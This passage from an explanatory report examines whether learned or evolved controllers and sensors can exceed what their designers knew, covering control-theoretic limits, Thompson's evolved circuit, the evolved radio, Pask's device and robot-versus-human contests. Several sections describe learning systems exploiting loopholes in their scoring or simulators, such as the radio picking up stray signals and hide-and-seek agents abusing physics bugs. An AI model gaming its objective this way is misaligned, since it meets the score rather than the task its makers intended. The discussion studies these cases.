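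The network's weights do not change during this, so strictly speaking it follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, but with a long memory. It differs from the thermostat in that no person decided how it should respond to each series of readings. That difference matters more for the knowledge limit than whether the rule changes while the robot is running.

Three-legged robots and robots with severed legs were outside the range of bodies that Liu and colleagues had generated, so the network went beyond what they had put into its training. It is less clear that it went beyond what they knew, because they explain that a robot walking on three legs has to keep its centre of mass above the triangle formed by its feet. They also list the hand-crafted generator of training bodies as a limitation, since one might be hard to design for other tasks.

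### A limit on what each reading can do

However a controller came about, there is a limit on how much a reading can help it. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit of information a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without looking. Their longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, puts the theorem in this form:

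ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open(max) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the thing under control before the controller acts, such as the position of an object, and X′ is its state afterwards. C is the state of the controller, which determines the action it takes. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of state x. Four equally likely positions have an entropy of 2 bits, and a known position has an entropy of zero. The other terms are as follows:

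- ΔH_closed = H(X) − H(X′) is the uncertainty that the controller removes when it uses its sensor.
- ΔH_open(max) is the most uncertainty that any single available action can remove without a sensor, whatever the starting probabilities.
- I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller. H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once we know what the controller has registered.

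The theorem follows because a closed-loop controller that has taken a reading is equivalent to an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty, H(X|C) on average. Its action can remove at most ΔH_open(max), leaving at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open(max). Subtracting this minimum from H(X) gives the right-hand side of the theorem. ΔH_open(max) has to be the maximum over all starting probabilities because a reading changes the probabilities that the action works on.

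Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four positions on a turntable, numbered 0 to 3, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. The only available action is to turn the table by some number of places. Without a sensor, turning the table leaves all four positions equally likely, so ΔH_open(max) = 0. Now add a sensor that provides one bit by reporting whether the object is in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3). By the theorem, the controller can then remove at most one bit of uncertainty. It does so by turning the table two places whenever the sensor reports the upper half. The object is then equally likely to be in position 0 or 1, so one bit remains. If the sensor reports the wrong half 10% of the time, a reading carries only about 0.53 bits, and at least 1.47 remain.

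No controller can do better on one reading, regardless of how it learned or how large its network is. A controller can do better by taking a second reading after a well-chosen action. Turning the table one more place puts the object in position 1 or 2, and the same sensor can tell them apart. The theorem limits what a controller gets from each reading, so a robot that moves to see more can eventually learn everything about the object with a one-bit sensor.

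With a different actuator, the robot may not need the sensor at all. If the four positions lie in a row with a wall at one end, the robot can push the object against the wall wherever the object starts, which removes both bits of uncertainty. But if every available action doubles the spread of possible states, as can happen in a chaotic system, the sensor has to supply at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. The theory of control over communication links has long included a similar threshold, but *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (2026) describes the limits due to sensing alone as a gap in the theory.

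A fixed rule can reach Touchette and Lloyd's limit. If a part may lie anywhere along a 16-centimetre strip, and a sensor divides the strip into 2-centimetre sections, a reading gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A controller that moves the part back by the measured distance leaves it within a 2-centimetre interval, which removes exactly 3 bits of uncertainty about its position. This rule is about as easy to understand as a thermostat's, and no learned controller could improve on it by this measure.

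With a noisier sensor, the best rule depends on a number that the designer may not know. Suppose that the part's position and the sensor's error both follow bell curves with the same spread. Moving the part back by the full measured distance then leaves just as much uncertainty, because the sensor's error replaces the original spread. Moving it back by half that distance removes half a bit of uncertainty, which is all the information in the reading. In general, Touchette and Lloyd show that the best fraction is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the position and N is the variance of the noise. A controller could estimate both variances from data, so the designer could reach the limit by supplying the equation and leaving the fraction to be learned.

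Entropy has a serious drawback as a measure of success, because a robot can reduce it and still fail at its task. A robot that always drops a cup in the same wrong place leaves no uncertainty about where the cup is. Touchette and Lloyd make the weaker claim that control requires reducing entropy, not that reducing entropy is the goal. A limit on how well a robot does its job also has to account for which outcomes the job requires.

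### The best reward a sensor allows

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a self-driving car should have only cameras or other sensors as well. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) use this dispute as the motivating example in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. They look for an upper limit on the reward that any controller could earn with a given sensor, regardless of the controller's form, training or computing power.

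For a single decision, they scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1. The limit depends on two quantities. One is R_open, the best average reward that a robot can get without looking. It is high for easy tasks, in which the same action nearly always works. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the true state of the robot and its surroundings. To combine them, Majumdar and colleagues use a standard measure of how far a probability p is from a probability q:

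d(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The bound is the largest p for which d(p‖R_open) is no greater than I. It holds because a controller given fake readings, unrelated to the real situation, can on average do no better than a robot that doesn't look. Switching to real readings can change the controller's rewards only as much as it changes the relation between readings and situation, and I measures that change.

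In the four-position example, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for naming the object's position and 0 otherwise. Without a sensor it is right a quarter of the time, so R_open = 0.25. With the sensor that indicates the correct half, it has two positions to choose from and can be right at most half the time. The bound is about 0.81, well above that maximum of 0.5. At p = 0.811, the first term of d is 0.811 × log₂(0.811/0.25) ≈ 1.377 and the second is 0.189 × log₂(0.189/0.75) ≈ −0.376, which add up to about one bit.

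The gap arises because the formula includes how much information the sensor gives but not which information. Another sensor might name the exact position 81.1% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. Its readings also carry one bit, and a robot that always acted on them would earn 0.811. The formula gives the same limit for both sensors, so the limit for the one that names a half cannot be below 0.811. The proof also works with other measures of difference, and some give lower limits here. Total variation gives 0.75, and the chi-squared divergence gives about 0.68. All these limits are valid, so one can compute several and keep the lowest.

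For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound to the last step and work backwards. They tried this on a robot in a row of five squares, with the goal in the middle and lava at one end. Over five steps, the robot earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. It does not know where it starts, but going left once and then right twice leads to the goal from every safe square. This plan earns 3.425 on average without using a sensor. With a sensor that reports squares at random, the bound was 3.5, about 2% higher. The bound is much tighter than in the guessing example, and it confirms that the robot hardly needs a sensor for this task.

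Catching a ball is different, because the ball may drift left or right with equal probability, so no fixed plan will work. The robot's reward falls to zero when it is half a metre from the ball. A model-based controller with a perfect sensor earned more than any controller could earn with a sensor whose error in horizontal position was typically half a metre. In the remaining example, a robot had to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed pillars. With a depth sensor that measured distance along 5 rays, no controller could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, a limit the researchers computed with 95% confidence. With 50 rays, a learned network avoided collisions about 86% of the time. An engineer with the 5-ray sensor could therefore stop looking for a controller that matches this network.

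*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) identifies a further reason the bound can be loose in longer tasks. The earlier method calculates how much a sensor could reveal about a robot that acts without sensor feedback, which might be almost anywhere. A good controller keeps the robot close to where it should be, so the sensor has much less to reveal. The earlier method therefore overestimates how much information the sensor provides, and the error is largest when feedback is most useful.

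Their remedy uses costs, which a controller tries to keep low, instead of rewards. For any cost J, they calculate the most information the sensor could give a controller whose cost is at most J, and then a lower limit, Φ(J), on the cost achievable with that much information. The best achievable cost J* must satisfy J* ≥ Φ(J*). A higher J lets the robot stray further, which increases the information the sensor could provide, so Φ(J) falls as J rises. J therefore equals Φ(J) at exactly one value, and J* cannot be lower than that value. In a simple problem with a known answer, this limit was over 80% of the true optimal cost at moderate sensor noise. For a simulated car following a path, it remained informative at every noise level, while a bound based on the uncontrolled car was useless. The refinement doesn't help with the four-position guess, because the robot acts only once and has had no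 chance to keep anything in place.

These formulas depend on the sensor, the available actions and the task, not on what the designers understand. The limit of 79% applies to a hand-written controller, a network that nobody can interpret and a gait that evolved over a million generations. A learned controller may outperform everything its designers could write, but it can't exceed that limit unless the robot has more rays. As long as people choose the sensor, their choice limits every controller that uses it, whether or not they realized this when they chose. If a sensor gives no information about something, as ANYmal D's gives none about the colour of a staircase, the limit on any single decision that depends on it drops to the reward for acting without the sensor.

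The computed figure depends on people's understanding in one respect, because it requires a mathematical description of the sensor. Majumdar and colleagues leave the case of an inaccurate description to future work. If the depth sensor also responded to heat and nobody had noticed, a controller that exploited this might beat the published 79%, but it could not exceed the sensor's actual limit. A machine that built its own sensors could raise even that limit.

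## Can a machine use physical effects and senses that nobody planned for?

The heat-sensitive depth sensor was an invented example, but real components also respond to things their designers did not intend them to. Wires pick up signals from neighbouring wires, transistors behave differently as they warm up, and a copper track on a circuit board works as a weak aerial. Engineers usually treat these effects as faults and design around them. A machine that adapts by trial and error on physical hardware might come to depend on them instead, and could then go beyond the knowledge limit or the sensing limit.

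### A circuit without a clock

The classic experiment used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a computer can rewrite in moments. The chip is a grid of cells. Bits in its memory determine which logical operation each cell performs and how it connects to its four neighbours. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson applied an evolutionary algorithm to a 10 by 10 corner of such a chip. Describing each cell took 18 bits, so 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

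The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. That is easy for a circuit with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges through a resistor at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer than the delay in any of its parts, which many people thought would be impossible.

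The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and gave the circuit a score:

fitness = (1/10) |k₁V₁ − k₂V₁₀|

V₁ is the output voltage added up over the five 1 kHz bursts, and V₁₀ is the same for the 10 kHz bursts. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could have the high voltage. Thompson tuned the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that circuits that just copied their input to their output would score zero. With exactly equal constants, those useless circuits earned a small score and the population got stuck on them. In earlier experiments, he had scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and that failed too. Thompson had to know how to reward partial success, even though he didn't need to know how a circuit could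 time the tones.

The best circuit of each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring of the higher-ranking circuits, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,800 the only remaining defect was rapid glitching on one tone. The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

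He then searched for cells that he could fix at a constant value without affecting the output. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, even an indirect one, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. In one case it performed much worse, although the value he had fixed was not an input to any other cell. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

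The manufacturer designed the cells for digital logic, in which every signal is either fully on or fully off. But each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and its signals behave digitally only if designers follow certain rules about feedback and timing. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the evolved circuit is full of feedback loops. He argued that a person designing it on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. He also thought the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though he conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The experiment is weak evidence about the performance limit, because nobody gave a good engineer the same task under the same restrictions.

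The circuit relied on its surroundings, so it worked less well when they changed. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures seen during the run, but began to make mistakes outside that range. Thompson tested this by heating it with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. He also loaded the final population of circuits into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score there, while another circuit came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations in the new position, the population again contained a perfect circuit.

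### What the circuit depended on

By 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained most of how the circuit told the tones apart. Each cycle of a tone has a high half and a low half. The high half lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. They found that the circuit responds to the length of the high half, and that its output settles on the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half.

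Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high at the start of a pulse, the main feedback loops fall into a fixed state, and the circuit then seems to do nothing until the input drops. Thompson and Layzell found that power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin and saw no activity. Finally, they built a detector from two spare cells to catch very short pulses, and it caught none. Yet some trace of the pulse's length must remain, because the circuit behaves differently after a long pulse than after a short one.

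They never identified that trace. The behaviour did not appear in a computer simulation, even when they varied its delays and stray capacitances, or in a copy of the circuit built from separate small chips. They ruled out self-heating and several other mechanisms. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away in a part of the chip that nobody designed to store it.

They did work out how the rest of the circuit turns this small difference into a clean output. When the pulse ends, one group of cells begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other groups convert the oscillation into a steady high or low voltage. The unconnected cells lie right next to the paths between these groups, and disturbing them alters the delays on those paths. The analysis also showed that the circuit is very unlikely to drift into a fault that the short tests during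 evolution would have missed, because every high pulse resets the loops.

This is a better case against the knowledge limit than any of the walking robots. The circuit depended on a physical effect that Thompson had not known about or put into the score, and it failed when its designers rebuilt it from parts that lacked the effect. The main effect probably belongs to that model of chip, rather than being a particular fact about one piece of silicon, like the position of a stone. If the timing had depended entirely on a local flaw, the best circuit would have lost far more than 7% when it was moved across the chip. Local quirks probably mattered only for the fine adjustment.

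The evidence on the explanation limit is less clear. Thompson and Layzell could say what most parts of the circuit did and predict its long-term behaviour, which is more than anyone had managed in 1996. But they could not explain its central mechanism, even though they were experts with full access to a circuit of only 32 cells.

### Repeating the experiment on newer chips

The manufacturer soon discontinued the chip. Its replacements had undocumented or encrypted configuration formats, so researchers could no longer evolve the bits directly. The work resumed after people reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) first checked whether supposedly identical iCE40 chips differ. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four of them and measured frequencies from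 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

They then evolved a circuit over 100 generations to produce pulses at a set rate. On two other chips of the same model the circuit gave no output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and it recovered when the chip cooled. These failures are much worse than the 7% that Thompson saw, but he had only moved his circuit to another part of the same chip.

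*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports successfully repeating the tone experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier attempts. Speed matters because each of Thompson's candidates took five seconds to test. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) evolves only the logical function of each cell, on a low-cost board with a current Xilinx chip. It uses a feature that lets a program change these functions without recompiling the whole design, which used to take hours or days.

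The effect can also occur without a chip. *Evolution in Materio* (2006) describes a tone discriminator evolved in a physical material that nobody had made into a circuit. It distinguished 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although some attempts failed.

To make evolved circuits less fragile, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them. Circuits that depended on the quirks of one chip would score badly, but evolution could still use effects common to all the chips. Researchers later tried a version of this on transistor arrays that controlled robots, evolving circuits that worked in several areas of an array.

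In 1995, before the tone experiment, Thompson and colleagues evolved an unconstrained circuit that steered a robot away from walls. The circuit took raw echoes from two sonars and drove two wheel motors, and it consisted of 32 bits of memory and a few other components. Evolution set much of its timing, which engineers would normally have tied to a clock. The robot still relied on sonars that people had chosen and installed, whereas Layzell's next experiment produced a circuit with an input that nobody had installed.

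### A radio in place of an oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect components through a matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches, and gave the algorithm ten transistors to connect. He left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm.

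Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in a network of transistors, and runs that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise. For average frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k (f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here k is a constant, a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency over 20 samples, which together took 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest rewards a steady rhythm, and the last bracket rewards closeness to 25 kHz. Below 60 Hz, only strength counted. Layzell foresaw that the circuits might pick up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, and he chose that cut-off so that they would earn nothing extra for doing so.

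Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain these either. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate, even when they included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit.

Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Their outputs were weak, 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They seem to have amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which happened to stay steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the input extremely sensitive.

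The journal *Leonardo* published a later account, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003), with an editorial change that made it read as though the researchers had arranged the aerial themselves. The journal printed a correction saying that the circuits had done this.

Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also responded to people, which counts against the sensing limit. When a person's hand came near, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earth connection. The radio explanation is a little less certain, since Bird and Layzell say only that it "seems" right, but it fits their measurements of the input.

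They found other unplanned dependencies. Some earlier circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because current had been flowing to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell could restart these oscillators by reloading them, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if he set the switches in the original order.

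The radio broke the sensing limit if the limit means that a machine can detect only what its designers meant or knew it could detect. A defender of the limit can point out that Layzell did supply the aerial, since he supplied the board, and copper responds to radio waves whether or not anyone intends it to. But if the limit also allows for means of detection that designers built in unknowingly, no physical machine could ever break it, and we could learn nothing from it about what designers understand. The first reading is therefore more useful.

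It did so without doing what Layzell wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which learning systems surprised their makers, calls the radio a form of cheating. A machine can acquire a new sense only if the sense improves its score, and here the score had a loophole. A robot that relied on stray signals in one laboratory to cross a room would fail in any other building.

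### Pask's electrochemical ear

In 1958, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew a sense on purpose. According to Bird and Layzell, his device was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes connected to a limited supply of current. Threads of metallic iron formed between the electrodes where the current was strongest. Each thread conducted better than the solution, so it tended to draw more current. Threads that carried no current dissolved back into the acidic solution. The supply was too small for every thread to survive, so they competed for current and the network kept changing.

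Some of the electrodes drove output devices, so that a person could see what the network was doing. If its behaviour improved, the person rewarded it with more current, which let more threads grow. The person did not specify where the threads should grow or what shape they should take. Temperature, vibration, chemicals and magnetic fields all affect how the threads form, so any of them could influence the output. Structures that responded to the right influence received more current and lasted.

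Pask took about half a day to train a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He also grew structures that detected magnetism and differences in acidity. Bird and Layzell give a success rate for the oscillators but not for these trials, so the evidence here is weaker.

Pask's ear and Layzell's radio went beyond their makers' plans in different ways. Pask knew which sounds he wanted the dish to detect, since he had to judge its responses, but he didn't design the ear. Layzell didn't design the radio or plan for anything to detect radio waves.

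### Learning new features

Cariani (1998), a hearing researcher who had studied Pask's device, used it to distinguish two kinds of learning. Most learning machines start with a fixed set of features, the properties their sensors measure, and learn which action to take for each combination. Other machines could change the features. Cariani says a device has a degree of epistemic autonomy when it can choose for itself what it detects, because it no longer depends on its designer to foresee which information a task will need.

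Suppose a robot has to separate steel bolts from plastic ones of the same size and colour, and its sensors report only size and colour. Practice won't help, because the two kinds of bolt produce identical readings. This is an extreme case of how fixed sensors limit any controller. Adding a sensor for magnetism would make the task trivial. Cariani notes that when the features are inadequate, the human designer normally has to notice and provide better ones.

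Bird and colleagues compare features and basic actions to letters of the alphabet. A machine that learns with fixed features can spell new words, while one that builds a new sensor adds a letter. As an example of learning with fixed features, they mention the Khepera, a small wheeled robot that learned to tell from size alone which objects were too heavy for its gripper. It learned a new category using distinctions that its existing sensors already made.

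Cariani lists four ways in which a device could change what it senses:

- It can place something between the world and a sensor it already has. A Geiger counter converts radiation, which people cannot sense, into clicks that they can hear. Cariani calls this prosthesis, and imagines machines that build such attachments for themselves.
- It can act on an object and observe the result, as a child does by poking things. The robot that rotated a turntable before taking a second reading did this. Active measurement needs no new sensor, but it ties up the robot's motors.
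- It can build an entirely new sensor. The immune system does so when it produces huge numbers of slightly different antibodies and multiplies those that bind to an invader. Pask's device was Cariani's only example of a machine.
- It can let the outside world disturb something within the device, and then form detectors for patterns in that disturbance. Vibrations passed into Pask's solution in this way, and Cariani thought the brain might do something similar when groups of neurons come to respond to new patterns in the signals from the ear.

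Ordinary robots already use active measurement. A network trained on camera images also forms internal detectors that nobody specified, which resembles the fourth method. Neither lets a robot respond to something that leaves no trace in its sensor readings. That requires a new attachment or sensor. In 2003, Bird and colleagues knew of no robot that could build its own sensors, motors and control mechanisms.

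### Could a simulated machine gain a new sense?

Most robots now learn in simulators, so it matters whether this kind of autonomy can arise there. Bird and Layzell argued that it cannot. Whoever writes a simulation must specify how each stimulus changes each sensor, and includes only the parts of the world that seem relevant, because a complete simulation would take too much computing. Every possible interaction between the machine and its surroundings is therefore fixed before the search begins. On their account, a sense is new only if the device itself determines which of the world's countless influences serve as useful signals, rather than choosing from a list the experimenter wrote.

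Their own experiments support their claim. The simulated circuit worked when Layzell added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, but he knew to add it only because he had already discovered the oscilloscope's role on the real bench. A simulation written in advance would have omitted the oscilloscope, along with the soldering iron and the computers across the room.

Simulated machines can find interactions that nobody planned. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of a box, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not standing on the ground. The programmers foresaw neither trick, although they had written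 every rule that made them possible.

These were new ways of acting, but a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, produced something closer to a new sense. A controller trained inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. It could read the network's internal memory, which a human player never sees, and it learned to move so that the monsters' fireballs fizzled out before they formed. The researchers had connected the controller to that memory, so it did not build a sensor, but they had not expected it to find anything to exploit there. The trick depended on errors in the imitation and did not work in the real game.

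Bird and Layzell are right that a simulation's programmer fixes all its rules, but the programmer may not have foreseen every interaction. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a program "which has not been put in" is similarly ambiguous, because "put in" could mean that the programmer wrote the rules or that the programmer foresaw their results.

Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, suggested a way to build a simulation without specifying any sensors. The simulated world would be a cellular automaton, a grid in which each square changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. An organism would be a pattern of activity in the same grid, started by its genome, so the program would not treat body and surroundings separately. The organism could evolve to respond to almost any process that the grid supports. This answers the objection that somebody has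 to write down how each stimulus affects each sensor, but the grid still contains only the processes that its rules allow.

The same approach could in principle work with real physics. If a simulator computed the electromagnetic field around every copper track in Layzell's laboratory, including the emissions from the computers, an aerial could evolve in it even if the programmer had never thought of aerials. The obstacle is the amount of computing required, which supports the claim in Bird and Layzell's abstract that simulating such a process is "practically impossible". But Bird and Layzell go too far when they say elsewhere that only physical systems can construct new sensors in the way evolution does. A year later, Bird and colleagues were more careful and called whether pure computation can produce new basic features "an undecided and controversial issue".

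A sense that evolves in simulation will work on a real robot only if it relies on physics that the simulator represents well enough. Thompson and Layzell could not have written the timing effect into a simulator, because they could not identify it even with the chip in front of them.

Even outside a simulator, a search can produce a new sense only if two further conditions hold, according to Bird and Layzell. The parts must have no fixed function, and they must be sensitive to many kinds of influence. Commercial sensors and motors are poor candidates because manufacturers design them to be selective, as when they make a camera respond only to light. A robot built from such parts could therefore practise for years on real ground without gaining a new sense.

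### Sensors designed by machine

Little work has followed Pask and Thompson. In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2024) says this is mainly because it is hard to physically change a robot's sensors while it operates. Researchers have instead let algorithms choose the number, type, position and range of sensors from a stock that people provide. Braccini reports that in one such experiment, the best robots came from runs that could vary both the controller and the sensors. These robots used fewer sensors than were available, even though the score did not penalize extra ones. Similarly, an evolutionary process at Sussex chose how many light detectors a robot's visual system used, but people had already decided that the system would respond to light.

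Braccini proposes adding a layer, the metasensor, between the world and a robot's existing controller. The metasensor has many more sensors than the robot normally uses, and a program with a memory that converts their readings into the kinds of signal the controller already accepts. If the robot has only light sensors, for instance, the metasensor would shine lights at them. The program keeps changing its conversion rule until the robot does its task well, while the controller stays the same. This could help when nobody can alter the controller, or when a robot's original sensors are inadequate for a new task.

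Ideally, the added sensors would be as unspecialized as possible. Braccini suggests an electric-field sensor that covers frequencies from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. The robot's designers would only need to know that some signals in that range might be useful, not which ones. The robot could still detect only what the supplied sensors respond to. In Bird and colleagues' terms, its designers give it a longer alphabet, but it does not add letters of its own. Braccini left testing to future work.

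A more developed line of research has computers design new instruments for signals that people already want to detect. Gravitational waves are tiny disturbances of space and time, which the LIGO observatory first detected in 2015 by comparing laser beams. Physicists designed LIGO and its planned successors by hand, using computers mainly to adjust details such as laser power. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes a computer search over the whole layout. The search starts from a large grid of adjustable mirrors, lasers and other optical parts that can represent many possible detectors, including LIGO. Because every part has continuous settings, the computer can improve the layout gradually instead of testing each arrangement. The search found 50 layouts that outperform current designs for next-generation detectors.

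Two later projects aim to reduce the computation such searches need and to extend their range. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains neural networks to predict a layout's sensitivity in place of the simulator. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning because some choices, such as which material to use, cannot be adjusted gradually. It aims to choose the hardware together with the software that analyzes its readings.

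People chose gravitational waves as the target and wrote the optical equations, so these detectors do not break the sensing limit. They are evidence against a performance limit on sensor design, because the computer's layouts beat the best that specialists had proposed by 2023. Like a strong chess program, the search started from rules its makers knew and found consequences they could not work out themselves. A search on physical equipment could go beyond those rules, but Thompson's run needed about 250,000 tests on a real chip, and that many would be impractical on LIGO, whose arms are each four kilometres long.

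## Have learned controllers beaten the ones engineers understand, and why?

The detector layouts that outperform LIGO's planned successors exist only in simulation. Physical robots are a harder test of the performance limit because their controllers also have to cross the reality gap. Since 2025, robots have beaten world champions at drone racing, ranked professionals at table tennis and Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres. But these results compare robots with humans, so they don't show whether the robots' controllers are better than those a good engineer could have written.

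### Robots against champions

In April 2025, software from Delft University of Technology flew a drone in a race against human world champions in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes an indoor course of 11 square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. The organisers supplied the drones and banned outside positioning systems, so the software relied on one forward-facing camera and the drone's motion sensors. A small neural network, trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

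The Delft drone won all three of its knockout heats. It completed two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but recorded no finishing time in the final. None of its opponents recorded a finishing time. Two human pilots who raced each other in a separate heat took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

The drone was clearly faster, but three heats are too few to judge its reliability. The team had trained several networks and found that the faster ones took more risks. The most reliable network succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights. Its best time was about 23 seconds, roughly the same as two human pilots' winning times in their quarter-finals.

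An entry with a more conventional design, with separate modules for vision, planning and control, flew at the same event. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* gives its top speed in the time trial as 43.2 kilometres per hour. The Delft drone reached 100 kilometres per hour, but we can't credit the whole gap to the learned controller, because the teams also used different methods to work out where their drones were.

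Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, set its speed record with a learned controller, which beat the engineered one. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to control the robot's 12 joints. On an outdoor running track, the robot sustained 5.2 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 1.6 for the default controller. They report a top speed, not an average over a stated number of runs.

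The default controller was not built for racing, so that margin is less decisive than it looks. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists the robot's "max nominal speed" as 1.6 metres per second. Spot is a commercial product that customers use to inspect factories and dismantle nuclear plants, where avoiding falls matters more than speed. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, its engineered controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls. A fair comparison would test the learned controller against one that engineers had designed to sprint.

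Ace, Sony's table tennis robot, has played only people. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) presented the first learned robot to reach amateur level. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players but did not beat either of the two professionals it faced (Sony AI, 2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports nine sessions from February to April 2026 against eight players with current or recent world rankings. Ace beat seven of the eight at least once. It won every match in five sessions, lost every match in one and had mixed results in the other three. Five of the sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires.

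Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, thought it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The professionals could still put more spin on the ball than Ace. The controller accounts for only part of Ace's improvement since 2025, because Sony also fitted stronger motors, removed over 4 kilograms from the robot and shortened the delay in detecting the ball.

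The running records are even harder to interpret. In August 2026, the Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, about 10% less than Bolt's record of 9.58. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) says that the robot's developer had improved its motors, range of movement and control software, and had redesigned its torso and waist to cut weight. In April, another humanoid had run a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Neither report says whether the robots' controllers were learned or compares them with engineered ones, so the races show progress in humanoid robots but provide almost no evidence about the performance limit.

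*Race to Recovery* (2026), a review of research on racing and drifting, calls reinforcement learning the strongest approach demonstrated so far when a vehicle is close to losing its grip, ahead of expert humans and model-based control. Checking whether it beats model-based control requires flying or driving the same machine around the same course with each controller.

### The same drone under three controllers

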